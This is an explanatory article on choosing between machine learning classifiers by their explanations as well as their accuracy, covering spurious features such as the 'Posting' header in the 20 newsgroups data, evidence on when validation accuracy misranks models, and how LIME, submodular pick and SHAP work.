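# Choosing between classifiers by their explanations as well as their accuracy

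## What an accuracy score leaves out when two classifiers are compared

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They attach the correct category (the label) to each example, then run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The program works from each input's features, or measurable properties, which for a text are often just the words in it.

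A classifier that had only memorised its training examples would label them perfectly but be useless on anything new. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the share that the finished classifier labels correctly, which is called the validation accuracy. These held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples. Developers choosing between two classifiers usually pick the one with the higher validation accuracy to deploy on new cases outside the collected data.

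The classifier with the higher accuracy score is sometimes the worse of the two. The score may overstate how well a classifier will do on new cases, or it may measure something other than what the classifier's owner cares about. Research on interpretable machine learning tries to make the behaviour of such programs understandable to people, so that they can also compare the reasons behind the predictions.

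### Two classifiers for religious posts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that sort messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Both are support vector machines, which look for the boundary between two classes that has the widest margin on either side. The messages come from 20 newsgroups, a well-known benchmark of about 18,000 posts to twenty discussion groups on Usenet, an early network of message boards. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and the other after removing by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts.

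The original classifier was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the other classifier on held-out newsgroup posts, but less accurate on a new set of web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues gathered these pages, 819 about atheism and 819 about Christianity, from the DMOZ web directory and human-curated lists.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
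| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The two classes of web pages are the same size, so guessing at random would score about 50%. The original classifier did only slightly better. The cleaned one classified about 190 more pages correctly than the original.

Part of the problem is the word "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples. Of those examples, 99% belong to the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with religion. It comes from the message header, where a line beginning "NNTP-Posting-Host" identifies the computer that sent the post. But training favours any pattern that agrees with the labels, so a classifier can learn to output "Atheism" wherever "Posting" occurs. If the cleaned classifier were 88.6% accurate both on posts with the word and on posts without it, adding that rule would raise its accuracy to about 91%, closing nearly half of the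 gap between the two classifiers.

Other accidents of the collection probably account for the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues found that "Host" and "Re" were also among the influential words, and that without the headers the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from the software library scikit-learn, which distributes the dataset, describes the same problem with a different classifier on four of the groups. The ten most informative words for the atheism group include "keith", "livesey" and "caltech".

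It is less clear why the header line is so unevenly distributed between the groups. Humanist's *Electric Mystic*, a guide to religious discussion groups, lists a moderator for soc.religion.christian, the dataset's Christian group. According to the *moderated ng faq*, the news software e-mails each message in a moderated group to the moderator, who posts the ones that pass. Messages sent this way may have arrived without the usual line about the sending computer, but this is conjecture, and Ribeiro and colleagues give no cause for the imbalance. If this is right, part of the original classifier's score came from a difference in how the two groups handled their mail.

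Held-out posts could not have exposed any of this, because they contain the same pattern. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plainer write-up of the research, reports that "posting" occurs in almost 20% of the test posts but only twice in the Christianity class. The dataset's split by date, which makes every test post later than every training post, doesn't help much, because the later posts went through the same software and the classifier could still use the names of regular contributors. So 94.0% is a good estimate of accuracy on posts from these groups in that period, but not on other writing about religion.

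When the scikit-learn developers stripped headers, signatures and quoted replies from the test posts, the F-score of their four-group classifier dropped from 0.88 to 0.77. The F-score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of posts assigned to a group that belong there with the share of the group's posts that the classifier finds. scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* advises everyone to strip the same text, and adds, "The F-score will be lower because it is more realistic."

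The newsgroup case has two limits. First, web pages differ from Usenet posts in more than their headers, and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points when tested on web pages, so words like "Posting" cannot explain all of the original classifier's drop. The comparison between the two classifiers is more reliable, because both were tested on the same pages and only their training data differed. Second, Ribeiro and colleagues set up the pair so that validation accuracy would favour the wrong one. The case shows that such a reversal can happen with ordinary data and an ordinary classifier, but not how often it does. The researchers do remark that many others had published classifiers for this task without noticing that they would not generalise.

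The pattern also appears in models developed after the support vector machine. In experiments on digits and on small photographs with added textures, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes image models that score highly when the texture matches the label but often fail when the two conflict.

### Features that stop working and features that nobody wants

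"Posting" is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the collected data for reasons that nobody should expect to hold in deployment. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example where the two meanings differ. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. Yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, and continue to do so in deployment.

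Machine learning researchers seldom apply the causal test. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found it in only 12. The most common standard, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation holds up on unseen data. Others were whether the feature was relevant to the task (104 papers), whether using it did harm (80), and whether a person would use it (53). Many papers mixed these standards. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition. Somebody about to deploy a classifier has to ask separately whether the correlation will last and whether using it does harm, because the two faults need different remedies.

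Suppose a news site trains a classifier to predict which articles a visitor will click. Sensational headlines attract clicks, and may well attract them next month too, so a classifier that gives weight to sensational wording may be as accurate in deployment as it was in validation. But the label records only whether the visitor clicked, not whether they felt cheated by the article and stopped visiting. Clickbait wording is then an undesirable feature, meaning one that still predicts the label in deployment but whose use harms something the label leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues use this example to argue that a practitioner might sensibly prefer the less accurate recommender, though they assumed rather than measured that clickbait drives users away.

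A little notation makes the difference plain. Let A_val be a classifier's validation accuracy, A_dep its accuracy in deployment, and V the value of what follows from using it, in whatever terms its owner cares about. For the two religion classifiers, with the web pages standing in for deployment:

A_val(original) > A_val(cleaned), but A_dep(original) < A_dep(cleaned).

In this case the estimate is wrong, and better data can correct it. Labelling a few hundred examples from the place where the classifier will actually work gives a direct measurement of A_dep, which is what the 1,638 web pages were for. For the click predictors, A_val and A_dep may be almost equal, and both higher for the model that exploits clickbait, while V is higher for the other model. More clicks from more visitors will only confirm the accuracy ranking. The owner needs a different kind of information, because accuracy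 is the wrong aim.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretable models to the same two mismatches: training data that do not represent the deployment environment, and objectives too simple for what people want. His example of the second is hiring, where an employer should care about productivity, ethics and legality, but typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) makes a related distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. Uncertainty is a matter of variance, which statisticians know how to quantify. For instance, a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy, and a larger one makes it more precise. Incompleteness means that the formal statement of the problem lacks something that matters, and the resulting error is not included in any margin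 around the score. A test set of a million newsgroup posts would have measured the original classifier's accuracy very precisely, but the figure would still have been useless to someone who needed to sort web pages.

Some cases are mixed. Abusive comments online disproportionately target minority groups, so mentions of those groups are a stable predictor of toxicity. Bell and Wang point out that a filter which exploits this will also penalise innocent mentions, and they cite research in which toxicity detectors rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Each of these mistakes counts as an error when checked against the labels, but together they may barely affect an average over all comments. The labels also record only whether a comment is toxic, not who is silenced when the filter gets it wrong. The feature is therefore undesirable under the definitions above, even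 though part of the damage consists of ordinary errors.

Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on how people use the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the hospital records because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. It was sound as a forecast under the existing care. But if a hospital used it to decide who needs care most urgently, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept their risk low, and the correlation would no longer hold.

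### What an explanation adds

Lipton observes that the usual performance measures require only predictions and correct labels. Two classifiers that give the same outputs on every held-out example therefore get the same score, even if they rely on different features. An explanation supplies some of the missing information by showing, in readable form, which parts of an input led a model to its prediction. For a text, it can be as simple as half a dozen words, each with a weight for or against a category.

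Ribeiro and colleagues produced such lists with LIME, which they introduced in the same paper. One of the lists for the original religion classifier contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A reader can see that this is odd without training in machine learning, and crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion were good at picking the better classifier from such explanations. Reading the posts themselves seems to help much less. In an earlier study by Groce and others, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the problem. In a medical dataset, the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Somebody scrolling through records and predictions would have great trouble spotting this, but an explanation would list the ID number among the reasons.

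An explanation can expose either fault because it shows which feature the model relies on and lets a person judge that feature using knowledge that is in neither the inputs nor the labels. Anyone who has seen a web page knows that it has no Usenet header, and an editor may know from experience that readers who fall for a misleading headline tend not to come back. But the person can misjudge the feature. The explanation can also be wrong about how much the model relies on it, meaning how much the prediction changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed, even if the explanation looks sensible. And a few explained predictions may miss a bad feature that matters only in other inputs.

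Not every choice between classifiers requires comparing their explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives postal code sorting as an example of a task that works well without explanations. It says explanations are unnecessary when either errors have no serious consequences or people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use for long enough to trust it.

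## Recognise when accuracy will rank two models wrongly

The classifier with higher validation accuracy is often the better one, but this ranking can be wrong when one classifier relies on a spurious feature. We can use simple algebra to calculate how unreliable that feature must become in deployment before the ranking reverses.

### The condition for a reversal

Take a task with two equally common classes, and call the suspicious feature the cue. The cue points to the right label in a share p of the validation examples and a share q of the cases in deployment. One classifier simply follows the cue, so its accuracy is p in validation and q in deployment. The other ignores the cue and works from the rest of the input, the content, with accuracy a in both settings. The cue classifier wins in validation if p is above a, and loses in deployment if a is above q. Accuracy therefore ranks the two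 wrongly when

q < a < p.

Suppose that p = 0.95, a = 0.85 and q = 0.50. On 1,000 validation examples, the cue classifier gets 950 right and the content classifier gets 850. On 1,000 deployment cases, the content classifier still gets 850 right but the cue classifier gets only 500, so its 10-point lead becomes a 35-point deficit. At q = 0.50 the cue is no better than chance, and below that it is wrong more often than right.

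Only the cases on which the two classifiers disagree affect the ranking. If, within each class, their mistakes are independent of each other, the cases divide up like this:

| | Validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| Only the cue classifier right | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| Only the content classifier right | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% |

In validation, the cue is right in 77% of the disagreements. A training procedure that used only these two predictions could do no better than always follow the cue. In deployment, the same policy is wrong in 85% of the disagreements.

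Most real classifiers use both the cue and the content. If a classifier follows the cue on a randomly chosen share r of inputs and the content on the rest, it leads the content classifier by r(p − a) in validation and trails it by r(a − q) in deployment. With r = 0.3, that is a lead of 3 points and a deficit of 10.5. Relying more on the cue widens both gaps but doesn't change the condition for a reversal. In this example the deficit is always three and a half times the lead, so a small lead in validation can precede a much larger deficit in deployment.

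A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses almost the same set-up. The cue is a colour that agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy climbs towards 99% while its test accuracy falls towards 14%. A classifier given only shape stays near 85% on both. Following colour alone would have given 98% in training and 2% in the test, so the ordinary classifier was still using shape to some extent.

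The cue is worth keeping if q stays above a, because the cue classifier is then more accurate in deployment too. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes this point about methods that keep only the features whose relationship to the outcome holds in every environment. When some causes of the outcome are missing from the data, other features may carry part of the missing information. If those features remain associated with the outcome after the change that actually happens, methods that discard them often do worse than ordinary training.

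A cue can also fail in only some new cases. Suppose it is right half the time in a share s of them and stays as reliable as before in the rest. Then q = 0.95 − 0.45s, which drops below 0.85 once s passes about 22%. A hospital where one scanner in ten is new could keep the cue classifier and still get better accuracy on average, though patients sent to the new scanner would fare badly.

The content classifier may lose accuracy as well, as the cleaned newsgroup classifier did. In general, then, validation accuracy ranks the two classifiers wrongly when p is above the content classifier's validation accuracy but q is below its deployment accuracy. Whoever is choosing can measure both validation accuracies, but q is harder to get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a toy model of the same kind to show that if every training environment contains the same shortcut, nobody can tell from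 the data that the shortcut is unstable. Estimating q therefore requires new data or knowledge of how the existing data arose.

### Why training favours the cue

In the worked example, training favours the cue because it is the more reliable signal. But classifiers also pick up cues when the content alone would be enough. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied deliberately easy tasks in which the content determines the label perfectly and the cue is right only most of the time. Models trained in the standard way still used the cue, which they attribute to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, in the training data.

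Their running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The majority group is the animals on their usual background, and the minority group is the cows on sand and camels on grass. If content (the animal itself) and background each take just two values, the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle. In this simplified version the failure does not occur, because a support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which separates cows from camels by content and ignores the background.

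Real images are less tidy, and this produces the geometric skew. The widest margin comes from the smallest weights that still classify every training example with some room to spare. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on images of handwritten digits, that the weights needed to separate the classes by content grow with the number of examples. They suspect that bigger samples contain more rare and difficult images. Separating the whole training set by content therefore takes larger weights than separating just the small minority group. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify the majority and only as much content as the minority requires.

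They prove limits on how far this goes. Let w be the weight on a cue that takes the values +1 and −1, and let ρ be the size of the content weights needed for the minority group alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. Then

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

If ρ = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. The training examples closest to the decision boundary have a margin of 1, and flipping the cue moves their score by 2w, or at least 1.2, so the classifier gets them wrong. If ρ is close to 1, the upper limit on w forces it towards zero. A stronger correlation leaves fewer examples in the minority group, which lowers ρ and makes the classifier rely more on the cue.

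The statistical skew comes from gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments. At the start, every example changes the weights by about the same amount. Examples that agree with the cue raise its weight and the others lower it, so the net change is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples that agree. That is 0.9 when p = 0.95 and zero when p = 0.5. Later the changes get smaller because the classifier already gets most examples right, and the minority group takes a very long time to undo the early mistake. Even in data where the widest-margin solution would ignore the cue, the cue's influence relative to the content shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

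To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one, which left the geometry unchanged because duplicates do not move any boundary. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, for both digits and small colour photographs. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers stress that no single mechanism accounts for every failure.

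In tasks as easy as these, a classifier that uses the cue and one that doesn't can both score close to 100% in validation. Accuracy then ranks them equally, and the difference in their performance appears only in deployment.

### How misleading cues get into the data

The crudest way for accuracy to rank two models wrongly is data leakage, where the collected data contain information about the label that will be missing, or mean something else, when the classifier is used on a new case. The patient ID number that tracked the diagnosis is an example. This could happen if a specialist clinic numbers its own patients, so that the number reveals who had already been referred there. The ID number would then be a nearly perfect predictor in validation, because the validation records come from the same register, but useless for a new patient who hasn't been referred yet.

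Collecting data in only a few places has a similar effect. Zech and others (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that networks could also identify which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in another's, so identifying the hospital helped to predict the disease. A model trained on the pooled images did worse on images from an outside hospital. DeGrave and others (2021) found the same kind of fault in COVID-19 detection models, which relied on features unrelated to the illness and failed at new hospitals.

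Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and the disease appears in 90% of the images from one and 10% of those from the other. A model that recognised only the hospital, from the style of its images, would be right 90% of the time without using any information about the lungs. At a third hospital, where all the images share one style, the model would give every patient the same answer. If half of those patients were ill, its accuracy would be 50%.

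Sometimes the data leave open which feature a model should use. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, a term associated with a 2020 paper by D'Amour and others. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) explain in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that several features may each support high validation accuracy, though not all of them are equally reliable on other data. Which one a model uses can depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its training examples.

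On Camelyon17, a benchmark for finding breast cancer in images of tissue, choosing a model because it leads by a fraction of a point in validation would be close to choosing at random. The slides come from several hospitals, which stain and scan their samples differently, and the final test uses slides from a hospital not used in training. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

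### How often this happens

In a study by Miller and colleagues, models that were more accurate on held-out examples were usually more accurate on data from a different source too, though Camelyon17 was an exception. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and after a standard rescaling the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on newly gathered ones. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among models first trained on other images, but 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Most models were less accurate on the new data, but their ranking largely stayed the same.

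This is good evidence for trusting validation accuracy in general, but weaker evidence for trusting it to rank a particular pair of models. The lines are fitted to models of very different quality, and a correlation over such a range can be high even if models a few points apart often swap ranks. The models in each comparison also mostly learned from the same task data, so the study covers few cases like that of someone who has removed suspicious features from one of two classifiers.

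Miller and colleagues' mathematical account of the straight lines supports the same conclusion. In it, the shift moves the data in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions rarely lines up with what a classifier relies on. The pattern can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A shift that removes the cue one classifier depends on looks more like the adversary's choice than a random one, even if nobody intended it.

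Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that the way test data differ from training data matters a great deal. They trained networks to label photographs of faces as male or female, and varied hair colour in two ways. In one test, they trained the networks on people with blond or black hair and tested them on people with other hair colours. In the other, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training photographs, but the correlation was different in the test photographs.

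| What changed | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hair colours | VGG11 | 99.02% | 91.32% |
| New hair colours | DenseNet121 | 97.27% | 89.31% |
| Link between hair colour and gender | VGG11 | 98.70% | 33.70% |
| Link between hair colour and gender | DenseNet121 | 99.80% | 24.15% |

The better network stayed better with new hair colours, but with the changed link, the network that had been 1.1 points ahead finished almost 10 points behind. Neither was then accurate enough to deploy, since guessing would score about 50%. The change also reshuffled the ranking of all six networks without simply reversing it. Another network, ResNeXt50, rose from second to first.

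Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because of the models they chose to compare. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds, retrained the last layer of each, and recorded the results after one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as validation accuracy rose. The pattern vanished when they plotted all the networks together and included only the versions trained for all ten passes. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

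Much of this evidence compares successive versions of one network, so it bears most directly on when to stop training. It still shows that the version with the best validation score can be the wrong one to keep. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens. They expect the positive pattern under mild shifts and more problems as the shift grows. They doubt that more data of the same kind would help, because a larger sample from a biased source is still biased.

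Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data and found that in most of them, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data still rise together. They conclude that spurious features do not change in a harmful way in these datasets, so the datasets cannot test whether a model is robust to such a change. If they are right, the correlation is poor evidence that spurious features are harmless. But these datasets may still resemble ordinary deployment, and the audit does not show how many real deployments involve harmful changes in spurious features.

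A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within most of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth, with 71,433 images. Across all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on most of the new images. In particular, models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

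That subset is startlingly large, but an optimisation procedure had searched for the images that would make the correlation as negative as possible. Chance alone does not explain the result, because the researchers checked it on models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The result shows that large groups of this kind exist, but it is little evidence of how often a hospital would meet such a mix of patients. For PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the procedure found a clearly negative pattern in only 6% to 8% of the test images. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their wording between the preprint, where they write that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of lumping different examples together, and the published abstract, where they write that it "can be" one.

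This work does not estimate how often the model with higher validation accuracy does worse in deployment. A sensible default is to trust a clear lead in validation when the new data differ only mildly from the old, and to distrust it when something incidental that correlates with the label may stop doing so in deployment.

### Warning signs to check first

Several checks don't require explaining any predictions. The easiest is to go through the input features and ask when each one was recorded and whether it will exist with the same meaning for a new case. Identification numbers, file names, timestamps and the make of the scanner are all suspect. Training a simple classifier on the suspect field alone then gives an estimate of p. If the name of the hospital predicts the diagnosis with 90% accuracy, a model that relies on it could wrongly rank above any model that doesn't use it and scores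 below 90%.

Another check is to hold out a whole hospital, website or year instead of a random selection of records, and see whether the two classifiers still rank in the same order. This works only if the cue differs between sources. Splitting the newsgroup posts by date, for example, left the header lines in place. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists variation between training environments as one of the conditions for learning which cues are unstable.

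Label errors are also a warning sign. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on a new data source negative. Retraining each candidate with several random seeds is another useful check. If the copies agree in validation but differ widely on a held-out source, the training data don't determine which features the model relies on, and a single copy's score means little.

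Unlabelled inputs from deployment are useful because they show how often the two classifiers disagree. In the worked example, the disagreement rate rises from 18.5% in validation to 50% in deployment. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) use a related signal in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*. They trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by how uncertain the group's averaged prediction was during training. The mean score was 0.357 on the usual test images, where accuracy was 83%, and between 0.538 and 0.640 on three newer sets, where accuracy was 57% to 71%.

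Agreement among networks is less reassuring than disagreement is worrying, because networks that have all learned the same cue can make the same mistake with confidence. Şimşek and colleagues found that photographs of planes over the sea got low uncertainty scores, although the sea is a cue for ships.

When there are signs that accuracy will rank two models wrongly, a small labelled sample from deployment may be enough to settle the ranking. In the worked example, the classifiers would disagree on about 15 of 30 such cases, and the content classifier would be right on about 13 of those 15. More labels are needed when the classifiers are closer in accuracy. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of cases and differ in accuracy by five percentage points, it takes roughly 300 labels for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

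## Produce explanations that allow two models to be compared

A labelled sample from deployment does not show which features two models rely on, and somebody may have to choose between the models before such a sample exists. Explanations can help if whoever produces them explains both models in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between the explanations may come from how they were made rather than from the models.

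LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to show that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", suits comparisons because it needs only a model's outputs, so the same procedure works for a support vector machine and a neural network.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME first rewrites the input in a form that people can read. For a text, this is a list of its distinct words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier may use a different form, such as word embeddings, which represent each word as a long row of numbers. For an image, each mark refers to a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and 0 means LIME has greyed the patch out.

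LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep and which ones, then drops the rest. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output, usually the probability of one class. LIME doesn't use the true labels, because the aim is to describe what the classifier does, whether or not it is correct.

Copies that stay close to the original count for more. If x is the original text, z a copy, and D(x, z) the distance between them, the weight of the copy is

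π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

For text, D can be the cosine distance, which is 0 when the copy keeps every word and grows as the copy loses words. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight decreases with distance. With a small σ, only copies missing few or no words affect the result much.

The last step fits a simple model g, which adds a constant to a weight for each word that the copy still contains. If f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, LIME looks for the word weights that minimise

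L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

A list of several hundred word weights would be unreadable, so LIME allows at most K of them to differ from zero. Trying every set of K words would take too long, since a text with 100 different words contains about 1.2 billion sets of six. LIME therefore chooses the K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, using 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that combines decision trees, here 1,000 of them) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

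### Two models on the same sentence

In *Explanations for ML Models*, Li and Lee (2023) teach the method with five altered copies of "You are a very nice person". A shorter text lets readers check every step by hand. Suppose two models sort posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity", and both give the post "Posting about atheism" a 0.90 probability of "Atheism". The outputs below are invented. The kernel width is 0.5, and the table covers every copy that keeps at least one word.

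| Words kept | Weight of the copy | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about atheism | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Posting about | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Posting atheism | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| about atheism | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Posting | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| about | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| atheism | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

With K = 2, the fits are exact:

| | Constant | Posting | atheism |
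|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Model B | 0.40 | +0.02 | +0.48 |

Model A reaches its 0.90 almost entirely through "Posting". Without that word its output drops to 0.45, and it switches to "Christianity".

With K = 1, each explanation can use only one word, so some error is unavoidable. For model A, the loss L is about 0.003 with "Posting" and about 0.23 with either of the other words, so the explanation is "Posting" with a weight of 0.44. Model B's explanation is "atheism" with a weight of 0.48, which leaves out the model's slight reliance on "Posting". A word missing from an explanation may therefore still affect the prediction a little.

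The weights from a least-squares fit are linear in the outputs. If both fits use the same copies, copy weights and chosen words, subtracting one explanation from the other gives exactly what LIME would have found by explaining the difference between the two models' outputs. The result is a single list of the words that make the outputs differ, here "Posting" at +0.43 and "atheism" at −0.43. The Lasso will often choose different words for the two models, and then both fits should be repeated with all the words from either explanation.

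### Choosing which predictions to show

Each explanation covers one prediction, and nobody has time to read thousands of them. Picking a few at random is risky because the sample can miss a word entirely. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, but six posts chosen at random would all lack it about 23% of the time. They would all lack a word that appears in 2% of posts about 89% of the time.

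Ribeiro and colleagues offer a better way to choose, which they call submodular pick. It starts by explaining every available document and collecting the results in an explanation matrix W, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an importance score

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij).

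Because of the square root, a word has to explain four times as many documents, with the same weight in each, to be twice as important. The coverage of a set of documents is the sum of the importance scores of all words that have a non-zero weight in at least one of them, with each word counted once.

The paper illustrates this with a matrix of 0s and 1s for five documents and five words. The entries below are illustrative, but they lead to the same choices as the paper's.

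| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds the document that raises coverage most. Documents 2 and 3 tie at 3.41, and it takes document 2. Document 3 would now add nothing, because document 2 already covers f2 and f3. Document 1 would add 1 and document 5 would add 2, so it picks document 5 next. Together, documents 2 and 5 cover every word except f1.

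Finding the best set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But the greedy set always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage that any set of the same size can achieve. If the reader will look at B documents, adding all B documents of the best set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best, so at least one of them must close at least 1/B of it. The greedy step closes at least as much. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original, which is never more than 1/e. For six documents the guarantee is slightly better, at 66.5%. The argument depends on coverage being submodular, which means that the coverage a document would add never increases as the chosen set grows.

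When Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare two classifiers, they made the greedy step alternate between the two sets of explanations, so words that matter to only one model could influence the selection. In their simulations, submodular pick's advantage over random choice was especially large when users saw only a few explanations.

The coverage score favours words that matter in many documents, so a set of documents with a high score may still leave out a cue that ruins predictions for a small group. It makes sense to add some documents on which the two models disagree, and some from any group that looks vulnerable. The method also doesn't carry over directly to images, because a patch in one photograph is not the same feature as a patch in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by something like their colours, but did not work out how.

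### Other kinds of explanation

The best-known alternative to LIME is SHAP, which Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, compares with LIME and with a gradient-based method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each one contributes. In this case the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. If N is the set of all features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

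φ_i = Σ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model gives the review "not good" a 0.10 probability of being positive. It gives "good" alone 0.90, "not" alone 0.40, and an empty text 0.50. Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.80 if it comes second, so its value is the average, −0.45. The value for "good" is +0.05, the average of +0.40 and −0.30. The two values add up to −0.40, the change from 0.50 to 0.10. One can therefore compare how much of each model's output a suspicious feature accounts for. But the values depend on the starting point, here the output for an empty text, which may differ between models.

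Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since 20 features already form about a million sets. Kernel SHAP approximates them for any model with a regression like LIME's, assuming that the features are independent, while Tree SHAP is for models built from decision trees. Gradient-based methods use the output's response to tiny changes in each input value. They aren't suitable for comparing a neural network with a random forest, because a forest's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

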